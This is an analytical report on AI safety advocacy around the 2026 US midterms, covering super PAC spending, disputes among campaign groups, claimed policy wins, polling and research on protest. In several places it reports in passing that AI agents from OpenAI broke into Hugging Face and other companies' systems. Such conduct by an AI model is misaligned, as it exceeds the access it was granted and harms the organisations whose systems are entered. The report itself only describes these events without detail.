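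By the end of September, the three super PACs in Public First Action's network had raised roughly $30 million from outside, about $24 million of it from the nonprofit itself, according to Transformer's tracker and its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). If Public First Action obeyed Anthropic's restriction, that $24 million came from people or organisations whose names it has not had to reveal. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the arrangement. The criticism is fair, and it is awkward for a movement that demands transparency from AI companies. Leading the Future was more open on this measure, since its super PAC named the source of nearly every dollar.

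Public First's known donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million of his own money. Transformer lists five other Anthropic employees who together gave more than $2 million to the network's main super PAC. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of favouring rules that would benefit its business. The company may well gain if customers and governments come to value safety. But its employees' views on AI risk often predate its success, and their donations are as consistent with sincere belief as with self-interest.

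### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored the state's RAISE Act in the Assembly. Transformer reports that Think Big spent $8.16 million against him (*Think Big*, 2026) and that Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting him. Nearly all the money that Leading the Future's network spent on opposing candidates went into this race.

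Bores lost, and Leading the Future had shown other legislators what might happen to someone who wrote an AI safety law. But the result is weak evidence of how voters view such laws. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Money alone can't explain the defeat either, because Bores's allies in this fight spent nearly twice as much as his opponents.

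The victory cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In October, Ron Conway, an investor and the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. That month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

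In other races, the networks' choices reflected their aims less clearly. Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte, the Republican who drafted the bill to preempt state laws, and Public First spent $1.62 million on Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. But both networks backed Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described him as the frontrunner when Leading the Future announced its support. Backing a likely winner may give a network access to him afterwards, even if AI had nothing to do with his victory.

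### How the sums compare

The networks' candidate spending dwarfs PauseAI's budget, though other political donors spent far more than either network:

| Group or donor | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | All its work, 2023 to mid-2026 | Less than $600,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | Maximum planned for its 2026 advertising campaign | $8 million |
| Public First network | Spending for or against candidates, to 1 December 2026 | About $26 million |
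| Leading the Future network | Spending for or against candidates, 2025–26 elections | About $37 million |
| Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC | 2026 elections | $166 million |
| Elon Musk | 2026 elections | More than $445 million |

The figure for Leading the Future comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on official filings. Those filings cover super PAC spending for or against named candidates, but not issue advertising by nonprofits. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms in total, while NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's total at $54 million or more. Each network can therefore claim that the other outspent it, depending on which count it uses.

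Think Big spent more than 13 times as much against Bores as PauseAI had spent on everything in about three years. But the safety groups with little money are mainly those that rely on volunteers. Public First outspent the industry's network in the race that both cared about most, and Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute was worth more on paper than the election spending of both networks and Musk combined. AI companies also have advantages that cost them little, such as their far more frequent meetings with British ministers.

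### The November results

Both networks were cautious in the general election. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

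Leading the Future's one large risk failed. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator defending a seat in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Republicans lost seats across the country that night, so data centres were probably not the only reason for her defeat. Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

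Leading the Future supported 48 candidates, of whom 41 won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided. Public First supported 17, of whom 10 won. These rates reflect how the networks picked candidates more than how much their money helped, because Leading the Future chose so many safe seats.

Public First's winners include people likely to write AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House. Jobs and Democracy spent $599,445 against Rutinel's Republican opponent. The tracker lists no spending by Public First's super PACs for or against anyone in Wiener's race, so any help he received must have come through the nonprofit or in some other form.

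Leading the Future can't rely on support from every candidate it has helped. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat on whom the network spent $1.1 million, wants federal guardrails.

But the industry needs fewer allies than its opponents do. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will be four votes short of that.

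## How do the groups work together, and where do they disagree?

Campaigners who lack enough votes in Congress have good reason to work together, and the Center for Existential Safety, founded by James Norris, tries to help them do so. It does little lobbying itself and mainly serves other advocates, including those who work on nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics.

### A group that serves other groups

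The Center for Existential Safety's main product is a list of more than 80 actions that individuals, organisations and nations can take against existential risks. Its *Introducing Collective Action for Existential Safety* describes the list as probably the most comprehensive and practical of its kind. The list suggests that individuals speak out, give money, change careers, volunteer, learn about the risks and prepare themselves. Anyone unsure where to start can take the Existential Safety Action Pledge or book a short call. PauseAI takes nearly the opposite approach, because da Rui and Fournes think a movement can rally only behind one clear demand.

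The Center also offers a monthly video call for the leaders of existential safety organisations. Each gives an update of up to a minute, and then they discuss strategy together and in small groups. The Center for Existential Safety's *Existential Safety Strategy Coordination Call* lists 23 participating organisations, including PauseAI, PauseAI US and the French centre CeSIA. At least three of the 23 are Norris's own. ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project are not on the list, which the Center describes as partial.

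Norris's International AI Governance Alliance had the much larger aim of creating a global body to coordinate AI research and share out the economic benefits, and of developing and enforcing a treaty with strict safety standards. The Center for Existential Safety's *Introducing International AI Governance Alliance (IAIGA)* announced it as a nonprofit that was incorporating in Geneva. Norris had consulted 30 organisations and found no consensus on what to do, though they leaned towards a multilateral approach, which they thought would be much easier to achieve after a catastrophe or a clear warning.

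Norris therefore presented the Alliance as a "Plan B" that could quickly produce a vetted treaty if governments suddenly wanted one. He was also supporting a slower effort by another organisation, which he did not name. MIRI's detailed draft agreement now meets much of the same need.

After the Center launched, a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that its website linked to Norris's coaching programme, Upgradable, and wrote that this "just screams grift". Norris replied that anyone could use the programme on their own for free, that he now rarely coached people, and that 95% of the more than 1,000 people he had helped had paid nothing. He offered to show the critic his bank records. He also said he sensed that the critic's hostility had nothing to do with him, and offered to help the critic explore it for free.

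His offer to open his accounts is a reasonable answer to the suspicion about money, but the link still gave newcomers reason to wonder whether they were joining a campaign or a self-improvement scheme.

There is very little independent evidence that the Center has changed anything. The Center reports that participants rated its calls five out of five, but doesn't say how many responded. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography *James Norris* credits Norris with helping to build 27 organisations, 59% of which have survived, but survival is a poor measure of influence. A joint campaign that began on one of the calls would be better evidence, but the Center's public descriptions of the calls mention none.

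It is also unclear whether the Center was still operating in late 2026. A copy of its website has a copyright date of 2024, and its launch announcement describes an organisation that was still forming. When Norris later discussed his work on London Futurists' *Humanity's final four years?* podcast, he was leading four organisations, including one called Survival Sanctuaries.

### Moyer's four roles

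PauseAI's idea of how the groups should divide the work follows Bill Moyer's model. Moyer, in *The Four Roles of Social Activism*, argues that a successful movement needs citizens, reformers, change agents and rebels. A handout based on his article, Commons Library's *The Four Roles of Social Activism*, adds that activists who understand this may feel less antagonism towards groups with different methods. Da Rui and Fournes assign the roles like this:

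| Role | What people in it do | PauseAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understand the problem and make concern about it normal | Science communicators, experts such as Yoshua Bengio, researchers who quit AI companies |
| Reformer | Brief politicians and draft policy | ControlAI, MIRI |
| Change agent | Organise citizens into a lasting political force | PauseAI |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the agenda through opposition and defiance | Groups that build on general hostility to AI |

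Da Rui and Fournes expect most people to think of PauseAI as a rebel because it holds protests, but they say the protests are meant to show how many serious supporters it has. They have a practical reason to avoid the label. Parts of the industry portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign agents, and a group with a rebel's reputation would be easier to dismiss in the same way.

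Watchdogs fit the scheme badly. When the Midas Project gives a regulator evidence that OpenAI may have broken the law, it acts as a reformer. When it embarrasses a company in the press, it acts more like a rebel, although it breaks no rules and does not oppose AI in general. Da Rui and Fournes don't mention watchdogs in their account of the roles.

Lawsuits are easier to classify. Waging Nonviolence's *What role were you born to play in social change?* renames the reformer an "advocate" and gives the example of a civil liberties lawyer who sues a city over its police stops. By that standard, the nonprofits suing five AI companies are reformers, even though they want a judge to freeze frontier development. Moyer accepted that reformers could ask for radical changes.

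PauseAI also defines the rebel partly by subject, whereas Moyer defines it mainly by method. Stop AI blocks office doors, which makes it a rebel by ordinary standards, but its complaint is about extinction. The four roles describe activities much better than organisations, because some groups play several of them. ControlAI briefs legislators and also pays YouTube creators to reach the public. PauseAI's German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and works closely with ControlAI there.

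Still, the groups seem to benefit from dividing up the work. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, someone from CeSIA wrote that PauseAI's French branch had publicly challenged prominent sceptics of AI risk, which would have been difficult for a policy centre like CeSIA. But the commenter added that many people want AI development to slow down yet seem reluctant to associate with PauseAI, and that the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI.

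Fournes attributed most of the difference to money, since the institute spent $17 million in 2024. But he conceded that people such as Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle ground. PauseAI's German branch had more success with academics when it made a milder demand than a pause, and 152 professors signed its call for the German government to support "red lines".

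### Friends inside the companies

The Center for Existential Safety offers "collaborative safety calls" for frontier AI developers. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks campaigners should condemn people who work for these companies, including the safety researchers. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, her post breaking with effective altruism, she wrote, "If you work for an AI lab, we will not be friends". She made an exception for employees who wanted to reveal wrongdoing or needed help to leave.

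Elmore criticises people like Joe Carlsmith, who left a large funder of AI safety work to join Anthropic, although he thought that what companies like it were building had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, an introduction to an interview with Elmore, reports that her one-word response was "Sellout".

Elmore explained her reasons to Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She argued that most technical safety researchers either work for AI companies or need their permission to study the models, so they cannot hold the companies to account. Those who own shares may also hope that their company wins. A technical method for controlling AI would not settle who should control it, which she thinks is a question for elected governments. Alvaro Cuba, her colleague at PauseAI US, commented under da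 Rui and Fournes's post that people who join AI companies otherwise hear little but praise.

Dave Kasten, who works with other AI safety advocates, objected in the same comments that Elmore's attacks were personal and unwarranted. She had repeatedly criticised him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. He said she had also attacked Amanda Askell of Anthropic and staff at Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to Kasten, even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, spoke up against her treatment of Askell.

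Elmore's tone has attracted some supporters and annoyed others. One reader who looked through her posts after Kasten's complaint became more interested in donating, partly because PauseAI US seemed unlikely to receive large sums from Anthropic's employees. Under her farewell post, a donor who had given PauseAI $30,000 told her that writing off people like them was a mistake. Another commenter cited a survey in which only 5% of Effective Altruism Forum users wanted to speed up AI development, but her complaint was mainly about people who stay friendly with the AI companies despite fearing their work.

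Campaigners have also relied heavily on insiders such as Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to the employees' letter in July, though their models' break-ins were a more obvious reason.

Elmore is right that a researcher who depends on a company for access is a poor substitute for a regulator. This supports outside regulation but does little to justify personal attacks, which could make insiders less willing to speak to campaigners. The quarrel may now do PauseAI US less harm, because the group has shifted its attention from protests outside AI companies to meetings with Congress. Elmore has moved from San Francisco to Washington.

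### Extinction or the local data centre?

There is also a dispute over what campaigners should talk about first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, argues that extinction is the worst opening for a public audience. It relies mainly on a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab published in March 2026. Researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

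The essay also compares PauseAI's London march of about 300 people with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. This comparison is weaker than the trial, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. A town can also refuse a building permit on its own, while PauseAI wants a treaty between rival powers.

ControlAI and PauseAI Australia put extinction first when they talk to politicians. The essay accepts that this has worked for ControlAI in Britain. A legislator can spend an hour with an adviser who explains an unfamiliar danger, but someone reading a leaflet will probably give it a few seconds. The trial is therefore better evidence for changing the public message than for changing ControlAI's briefings. It also took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so campaigners then had fewer concrete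 examples of AI escaping control.

Leading on present harms may also attract supporters who don't want limits on training. The trial measured people's willingness to act, but someone it moved to act on data centres may want cheaper electricity instead. In response, the essay cites the case of Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death a coroner partly blamed on online content. Public anger about her case contributed to the Online Safety Act, which ministers have since extended to other dangers, including AI chatbots.

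That precedent shows that a law can grow well beyond the harm that inspired it, but the Act has mostly expanded to more kinds of online content and services. To get from a dispute about a data centre's water supply to a ban on superintelligence, campaigners would still have to persuade people of a different argument. PauseAI is trying this with its jobs campaign.

Softening the message does not guarantee success. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* describes a common view among AI safety advocates that demanding a pause would alienate possible supporters, and that they should settle for small improvements. It cites SB 1047, which required fairly little of developers but still failed. But a weaker bill, SB 53, became law a year later.

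### Which allies?

People who join PauseAI already have mixed motives, and campaigners disagree about whether to seek out whole organisations that oppose AI for other reasons. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* supports doing so. It counts more than 800 community groups fighting data centres in 49 American states. In 2025 such opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction. The essay concludes that allies can be "strategically useful" without sharing campaigners' beliefs.

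The Future of Life Institute has acted on much the same principle. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which it helped to coordinate, says that AI companies should not have undue influence over the rules that govern them, and that an AI system doing the work of a doctor or lawyer should have the same duties to the people it serves. The Center for AI Safety argued in its newsletter that the range of people who signed the institute's earlier statement on superintelligence made it harder for critics to dismiss the risk as a fringe concern.

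Da Rui and Fournes are more cautious. They are wary of what they describe as an inflammatory and sometimes violent culture among people who are simply against AI, and they want PauseAI to keep its distance from general anti-AI feeling. They think that if the public came to see PauseAI's members as Luddites, the damage would take a long time to repair. They would publicly disown any group that advocated violence.

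In practice, PauseAI works with groups that have other concerns. It marched through London with Pull the Plug, and its French branch recruited six partner organisations for the jobs campaign. It seems to accept any ally that behaves peacefully and will support PauseAI's demand for that march or campaign, whatever the ally's reasons.

The Alliance for Secure AI tries to win over conservatives and religious believers, whom a movement with roots in Oxford philosophy and Silicon Valley might otherwise not reach. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, has led it since its launch in 2025. It ran advertisements in Washington that year to try to bring right and left together, and later joined Public Citizen in the November lawsuit.

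Religious believers may have their own reasons for concern. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI and human dignity. Someone who objects to superintelligence because it would replace human beings might still object even if engineers proved it was safe, whereas PauseAI wants only a temporary pause. Such objectors and PauseAI can work together for years before this difference matters.

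Conservative outreach also guards against a danger that *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* identifies. If one party adopts AI safety as its own cause, the other may turn against it, as happened with climate change in the United States. It is hard to say how far the Alliance has prevented this. Republicans such as Marsha Blackburn have also opposed the industry's plans, but senators' votes do not show which campaign persuaded them.

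### Critics who reject the frame

Some critics think campaigners should not organise around existential risk at all. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach" that dominates research on the subject. Its followers define an existential catastrophe as the loss of enormous future value, which need not involve any deaths. Cremer and Kemp argue that this definition depends on moral beliefs most people do not share, including the hope that technology will transform human beings. They also consider the approach undemocratic because it suits the interests of elites who are adding to the danger.

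Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to this school of thought, is harsher. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that many of the people building advanced AI and many of those warning about it share utopian ideas rooted in eugenics. In their view, talk about humanity's distant future distracts from the people AI is already hurting.

There is some evidence against the claim that discussing existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments do not show how legislators or donors divide their time and money, which may be a better measure of distraction.

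Campaigners can also answer that their case doesn't depend on utopian beliefs, because someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to oppose a technology that might kill them all. Da Rui and Fournes expect their movement to grow faster as people come to see it as a way to protect themselves rather than as a cause for future generations.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism fits Bliss's lawyers and some of the movement's early donors better than it fits PauseAI, which wants democratic control over superintelligence. Elmore shares part of it. She told Shapira that some people at the centre of the old AI safety community hope their own companies will win and bring about "a brave new world", and she compared this to a coup against everyone on Earth.

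## What evidence is there that the campaigns changed policy?

The groups' disputes over tactics are harder to settle because nobody knows which tactics worked. Several causes usually act on a policy at once. In the summer before Amodei and Altman endorsed a slower pace, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, more than a thousand employees signed a letter, and protesters marched through San Francisco. Nobody can observe what would have happened if one of these events had not occurred.

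Groups also report their own successes, which they have an incentive to overstate to donors. A biography for a talk at Harvard describes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, as "a central figure" behind SB 53. That may well be true, but a speaker's biography is not independent evidence. Other claims rest on signatures, meetings or video views, which are easy to count but don't show that policy changed. The comparison of ControlAI with eight other campaigns measured how quickly they gained supporters, not whether they changed the law.

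Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the campaign make its demand before the decision? If it did, it is a possible cause, but so is everything else that came first.
2. Does the official text contain the campaign's wording? A distinctive definition is good evidence, while a phrase that everyone was using is not.
3. Do the people who made the decision credit the campaign? Politicians sometimes thank allies out of politeness, or keep quiet about lobbyists, so their word is most useful alongside documents.
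4. Would the same thing probably have happened anyway? This matters most and is the hardest to answer.

### Five claimed successes

A claim counts as "shown" below if documents or decision-makers connect the campaign with the result. It is "plausible" if the campaign had a realistic way to influence the result but others did too. It is "unsupported" if little besides timing supports it and there are better explanations.

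| Claim | Did the campaign come first? | Is its wording in the text? | Do decision-makers credit it? | Would it have happened anyway? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups helped to make SB 53 law | Yes, starting with the 2024 bill | Partly; Newsom's experts supplied much of the outline | A legislative committee's record names three groups as co-sponsors | Perhaps, in another form or later | Shown |
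| Safety groups helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium | Yes | No text to compare, because the Senate deleted the proposal | Senator Blackburn was the visible leader | Probably, with so many other opponents | Plausible |
| ControlAI helped to bring about the prohibition bills | Yes | The British definition is almost identical to its draft; the American one differs | Sobel thanked it; Sanders and Casar's announcement did not mention it | Unlikely in Britain, unclear in the US | Shown for the British bill, plausible for the American |
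| PauseAI UK's letter led Google DeepMind to give earlier testing access | Yes | No public agreement to compare | PauseAI cites no statement from Google or the institute | Quite possibly | Plausible |
| Campaigns led AI companies to call for a slowdown | Yes, by three years | Campaigners asked for a pause; the companies offered "pacing" | Insiders point to their own models | Probably, after the summer's break-ins | Unsupported |

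The grade for SB 53 covers only the claim that the groups helped make the law, which is on record. There is no record of how different the law would have been without them. The British bill is the best-documented case, because a campaign group wrote it and an MP introduced it. It also has the least legal force of the successes, because the government refused to support it.

Many opponents of the moratorium were motivated by concerns other than extinction. In November 2025, Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that a critic of the White House's plans had named the child-safety movement, religious Americans and workers as the voters Trump needed to hear from. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters published a month later by the campaign group Demand Progress, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less inclined to vote for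 a Democrat in Congress who supported blocking state AI laws. In Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, a Demand Progress campaigner explained voters' anger by pointing to chatbots that told teenagers to kill themselves. Both articles appeared after the Senate's vote in July, so they show who made up the wider opposition but not what changed any senator's mind.

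Alarm among their own staff explains the companies' calls for a slowdown more directly than the campaigns do. Reporters who had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies found them "increasingly spooked", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), which notes that these insiders see models the public has not. The existential-risk movement probably did shape how some of them think, and its donors probably paid for some of their training. But that would be a success for the older strategy of persuading elites, not for the marches and open letters since 2023.

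### What Americans have told pollsters

Groups that rely on public pressure might influence policy by first changing public opinion. The Pew Research Center has the longest consistent series of surveys on opinion about AI. It asks American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) put the question to 3,488 people in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

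The share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. By the start of August 2023 it had risen to 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The two famous open letters appeared during the months of that rise, as ChatGPT was becoming popular, so the letters may have contributed. But PauseAI, ControlAI and the Midas Project did nearly all their work in the three years after the rise, when the share hardly changed.

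Overall concern held steady, but between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for most of the shift. Majorities in both parties still support oversight, but AI may become a more partisan issue than campaigners hope.

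Pew's question covers many kinds of concern about AI, from job losses to students becoming lazy. YouGov asked specifically about extinction in April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter. Of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned that AI would end the human race and 27% were somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. The combined share was 36% in a YouGov survey of 1,110 people in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov reported that it then rose during 2025, well before the break-ins of 2026.

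Fear of extinction therefore fell while the groups campaigning about it were growing. The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the 2023 question followed two others that could have influenced people's answers. YouGov has also found that 41% worry that "a technology" will end the human race, but that figure is not comparable because the question was not about AI alone.

The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good also fell and then rose again, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026).

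### Support for a pause

Most Americans wanted to slow AI down before most of these groups existed or had much of an audience. In spring 2023, between 58% and 61% supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the wording. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* and *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported similar caution in two polls later that year for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger regulation. The later figures in the table come from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Blue Rose Research (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

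| Date | Sample | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 1,001 voters | Whether to slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% yes |
| July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Whether to pause, temporarily, AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% in favour, 16% against |
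| December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Whether to develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| March 2026 | 6,594 people | How they feel about the pace of AI | 57% too fast, 26% right, 2% too slow |
| June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Federal oversight of advanced AI, in eight different wordings | 59% to 78% in favour |

The 2025 question about a pause began with the statement that "some experts" had proposed one, and it described the pause as temporary, both of which make it easier to say yes. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group with an interest in the answer, asked about an immediate pause until safety is proven and found just under two-thirds in favour.

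In the June 2026 poll, support for the same broad idea varied by 19 points depending on the wording, and was lowest for national security tests of the most capable models. Support for banning data centres also fell by 19 points when the AI Policy Institute offered voters the alternative of a data centre with compulsory safeguards. Voters generally preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation.

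A CBS News poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026, the week after Coxon resigned, fits this pattern. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Such respondents might accept the audits in the Illinois law and still reject the pause that PauseAI wants, if they thought China would ignore it.

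### How much do voters care?

In a late-September Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter AI guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). They were answering a question about the subject rather than raising it themselves.

In its *Most Important Problem* series, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem without giving them a list. From spring to autumn 2026, no more than 1% named the advancement of computers or technology. This supports PauseAI's claim that politicians face "no political constituency that cares about existential risk", and suggests that PauseAI had not yet built one.

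Data centres mattered in the November 2026 elections but were not voters' most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Before the election, Wisconsin voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

Most of the opposition to data centres has little to do with extinction. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans, in which 65% opposed having a data centre nearby. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. A new member of Congress who won votes by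 opposing a data centre has learned that AI companies are unpopular, but can't conclude from this that voters want a treaty.

### Did campaigns or events move opinion?

Pew finished its 2026 survey about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it cannot show whether opinion changed over the summer. Other polls show no surge in concern. In May, 71% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said so and 27% called the pace about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the lower figure does not prove that concern fell. To measure the effect of the break-ins and the resignation, one pollster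 would have to ask the same question before July and after September.

Expectations about jobs changed more clearly. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of respondents who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Neither the summer's incidents nor warnings about extinction are an obvious cause of this rise, and people could see AI changing their own workplaces.

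Events had a much more visible effect on attention. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar warning when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and a safety researcher's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Fortune (2026) concluded that the reach of Coxon's post and the political climate were new, but that the argument was not obviously new. By September, readers had also heard about two months of break-ins, unlike Leike's readers in 2024. Years of campaigning may also have made the warning more familiar, but they had done little to draw attention to the February resignation.

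The Center for AI Safety has reason to credit advocacy, but it gave a similar explanation for the change in Washington that spring. Its *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* connected the new interest with the release of two powerful models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5.

The Argument, an American political magazine, expects a crisis to do more than persuasion to make voters care about AI. It compares the issue with abortion. Most Americans opposed overturning Roe v. Wade, but polls did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court made it. If AI follows the same course, surveys taken before a disaster could greatly underestimate how voters would react to one.

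The evidence so far suggests that events, more than campaigns, made people pay attention in 2026. The groups probably contributed by having something ready when that happened. PauseAI could recruit the people Coxon had alarmed, and ControlAI had drafted its bill months before he resigned.

### What research on protest suggests

Researchers know more about how protest works in other movements, especially climate activism. One of their main questions is how a movement's radical flank, the groups with more extreme tactics or demands, affects the rest of the movement. It can make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison or discredit the whole movement.

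In spring 2022, Social Change Lab commissioned three surveys, each of about 2,000 British people, before, during and after most of a wave of disruptive protests by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. Support for climate policies did not fall. The surveys covered only three weeks and had no comparison group, so other news could have hidden a small drop in support.

Later that year, Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway. The share of British people who said they supported Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more strongly with Friends of the Earth. The increase was modest, and this kind of survey cannot fully rule out other causes.

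Experiments handle that problem better, because researchers decide at random who reads about which protest. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* describes studies that compared a peaceful movement, a peaceful main group with a radical flank, and a violent movement. In one version, 455 Americans read an invented newspaper article about a campaign to ban fracking in a Utah county. In another, people identified significantly more with the main group when it had a radical flank than when the whole movement was peaceful. The researchers concluded that the flank helped the moderates more than it harmed the radicals.

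Extreme tactics can also reduce support for a group while increasing concern for its cause. In experiments reported by Anthropocene Magazine (2025), people felt less connected to extreme climate protesters and less willing to support them. But in the second experiment, to the researchers' surprise, reading about extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, than reading about moderate ones did. Earlier experiments with fictional Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests had found that extreme actions reduced support for the movement, and in the anti-Trump case they seemed to damage the cause as well.

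If AI protests work like climate protests, Stop AI's blockades might make the group unpopular while making people more worried about AI and warmer towards PauseAI. I doubt the effect would be large, because the public would have to know about Stop AI and be able to tell it apart from PauseAI. Over 92% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil after its motorway protests, and Stop AI is almost certainly far less well known. Telling the two groups apart is also harder when both appear in the same article about an attack on Sam Altman's home.

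Extra concern may also help AI campaigners less, because most Americans already want AI to slow down but the groups lack voters who treat it as a priority. The climate studies mostly measured sympathy, concern and intentions. They did not test whether protest changes how people vote or whether it can help produce a treaty between rival powers.

Results from animal campaigns apply mainly to narrow demands on AI companies. A food company that gives up eggs from caged hens loses some money, whereas an AI company that stops training expects to lose to its competitors. Public pressure might therefore get an AI company to publish a missing document, as the Midas Project hopes, but not to stop training.

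The most relevant study of AI advocacy is Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial, in which reading about extinction did far less to make British adults willing to act than reading about environmental harm. The trial tested messages, so PauseAI could use the results to write a leaflet, but they don't show whether a march or a blockade would change anyone's mind.
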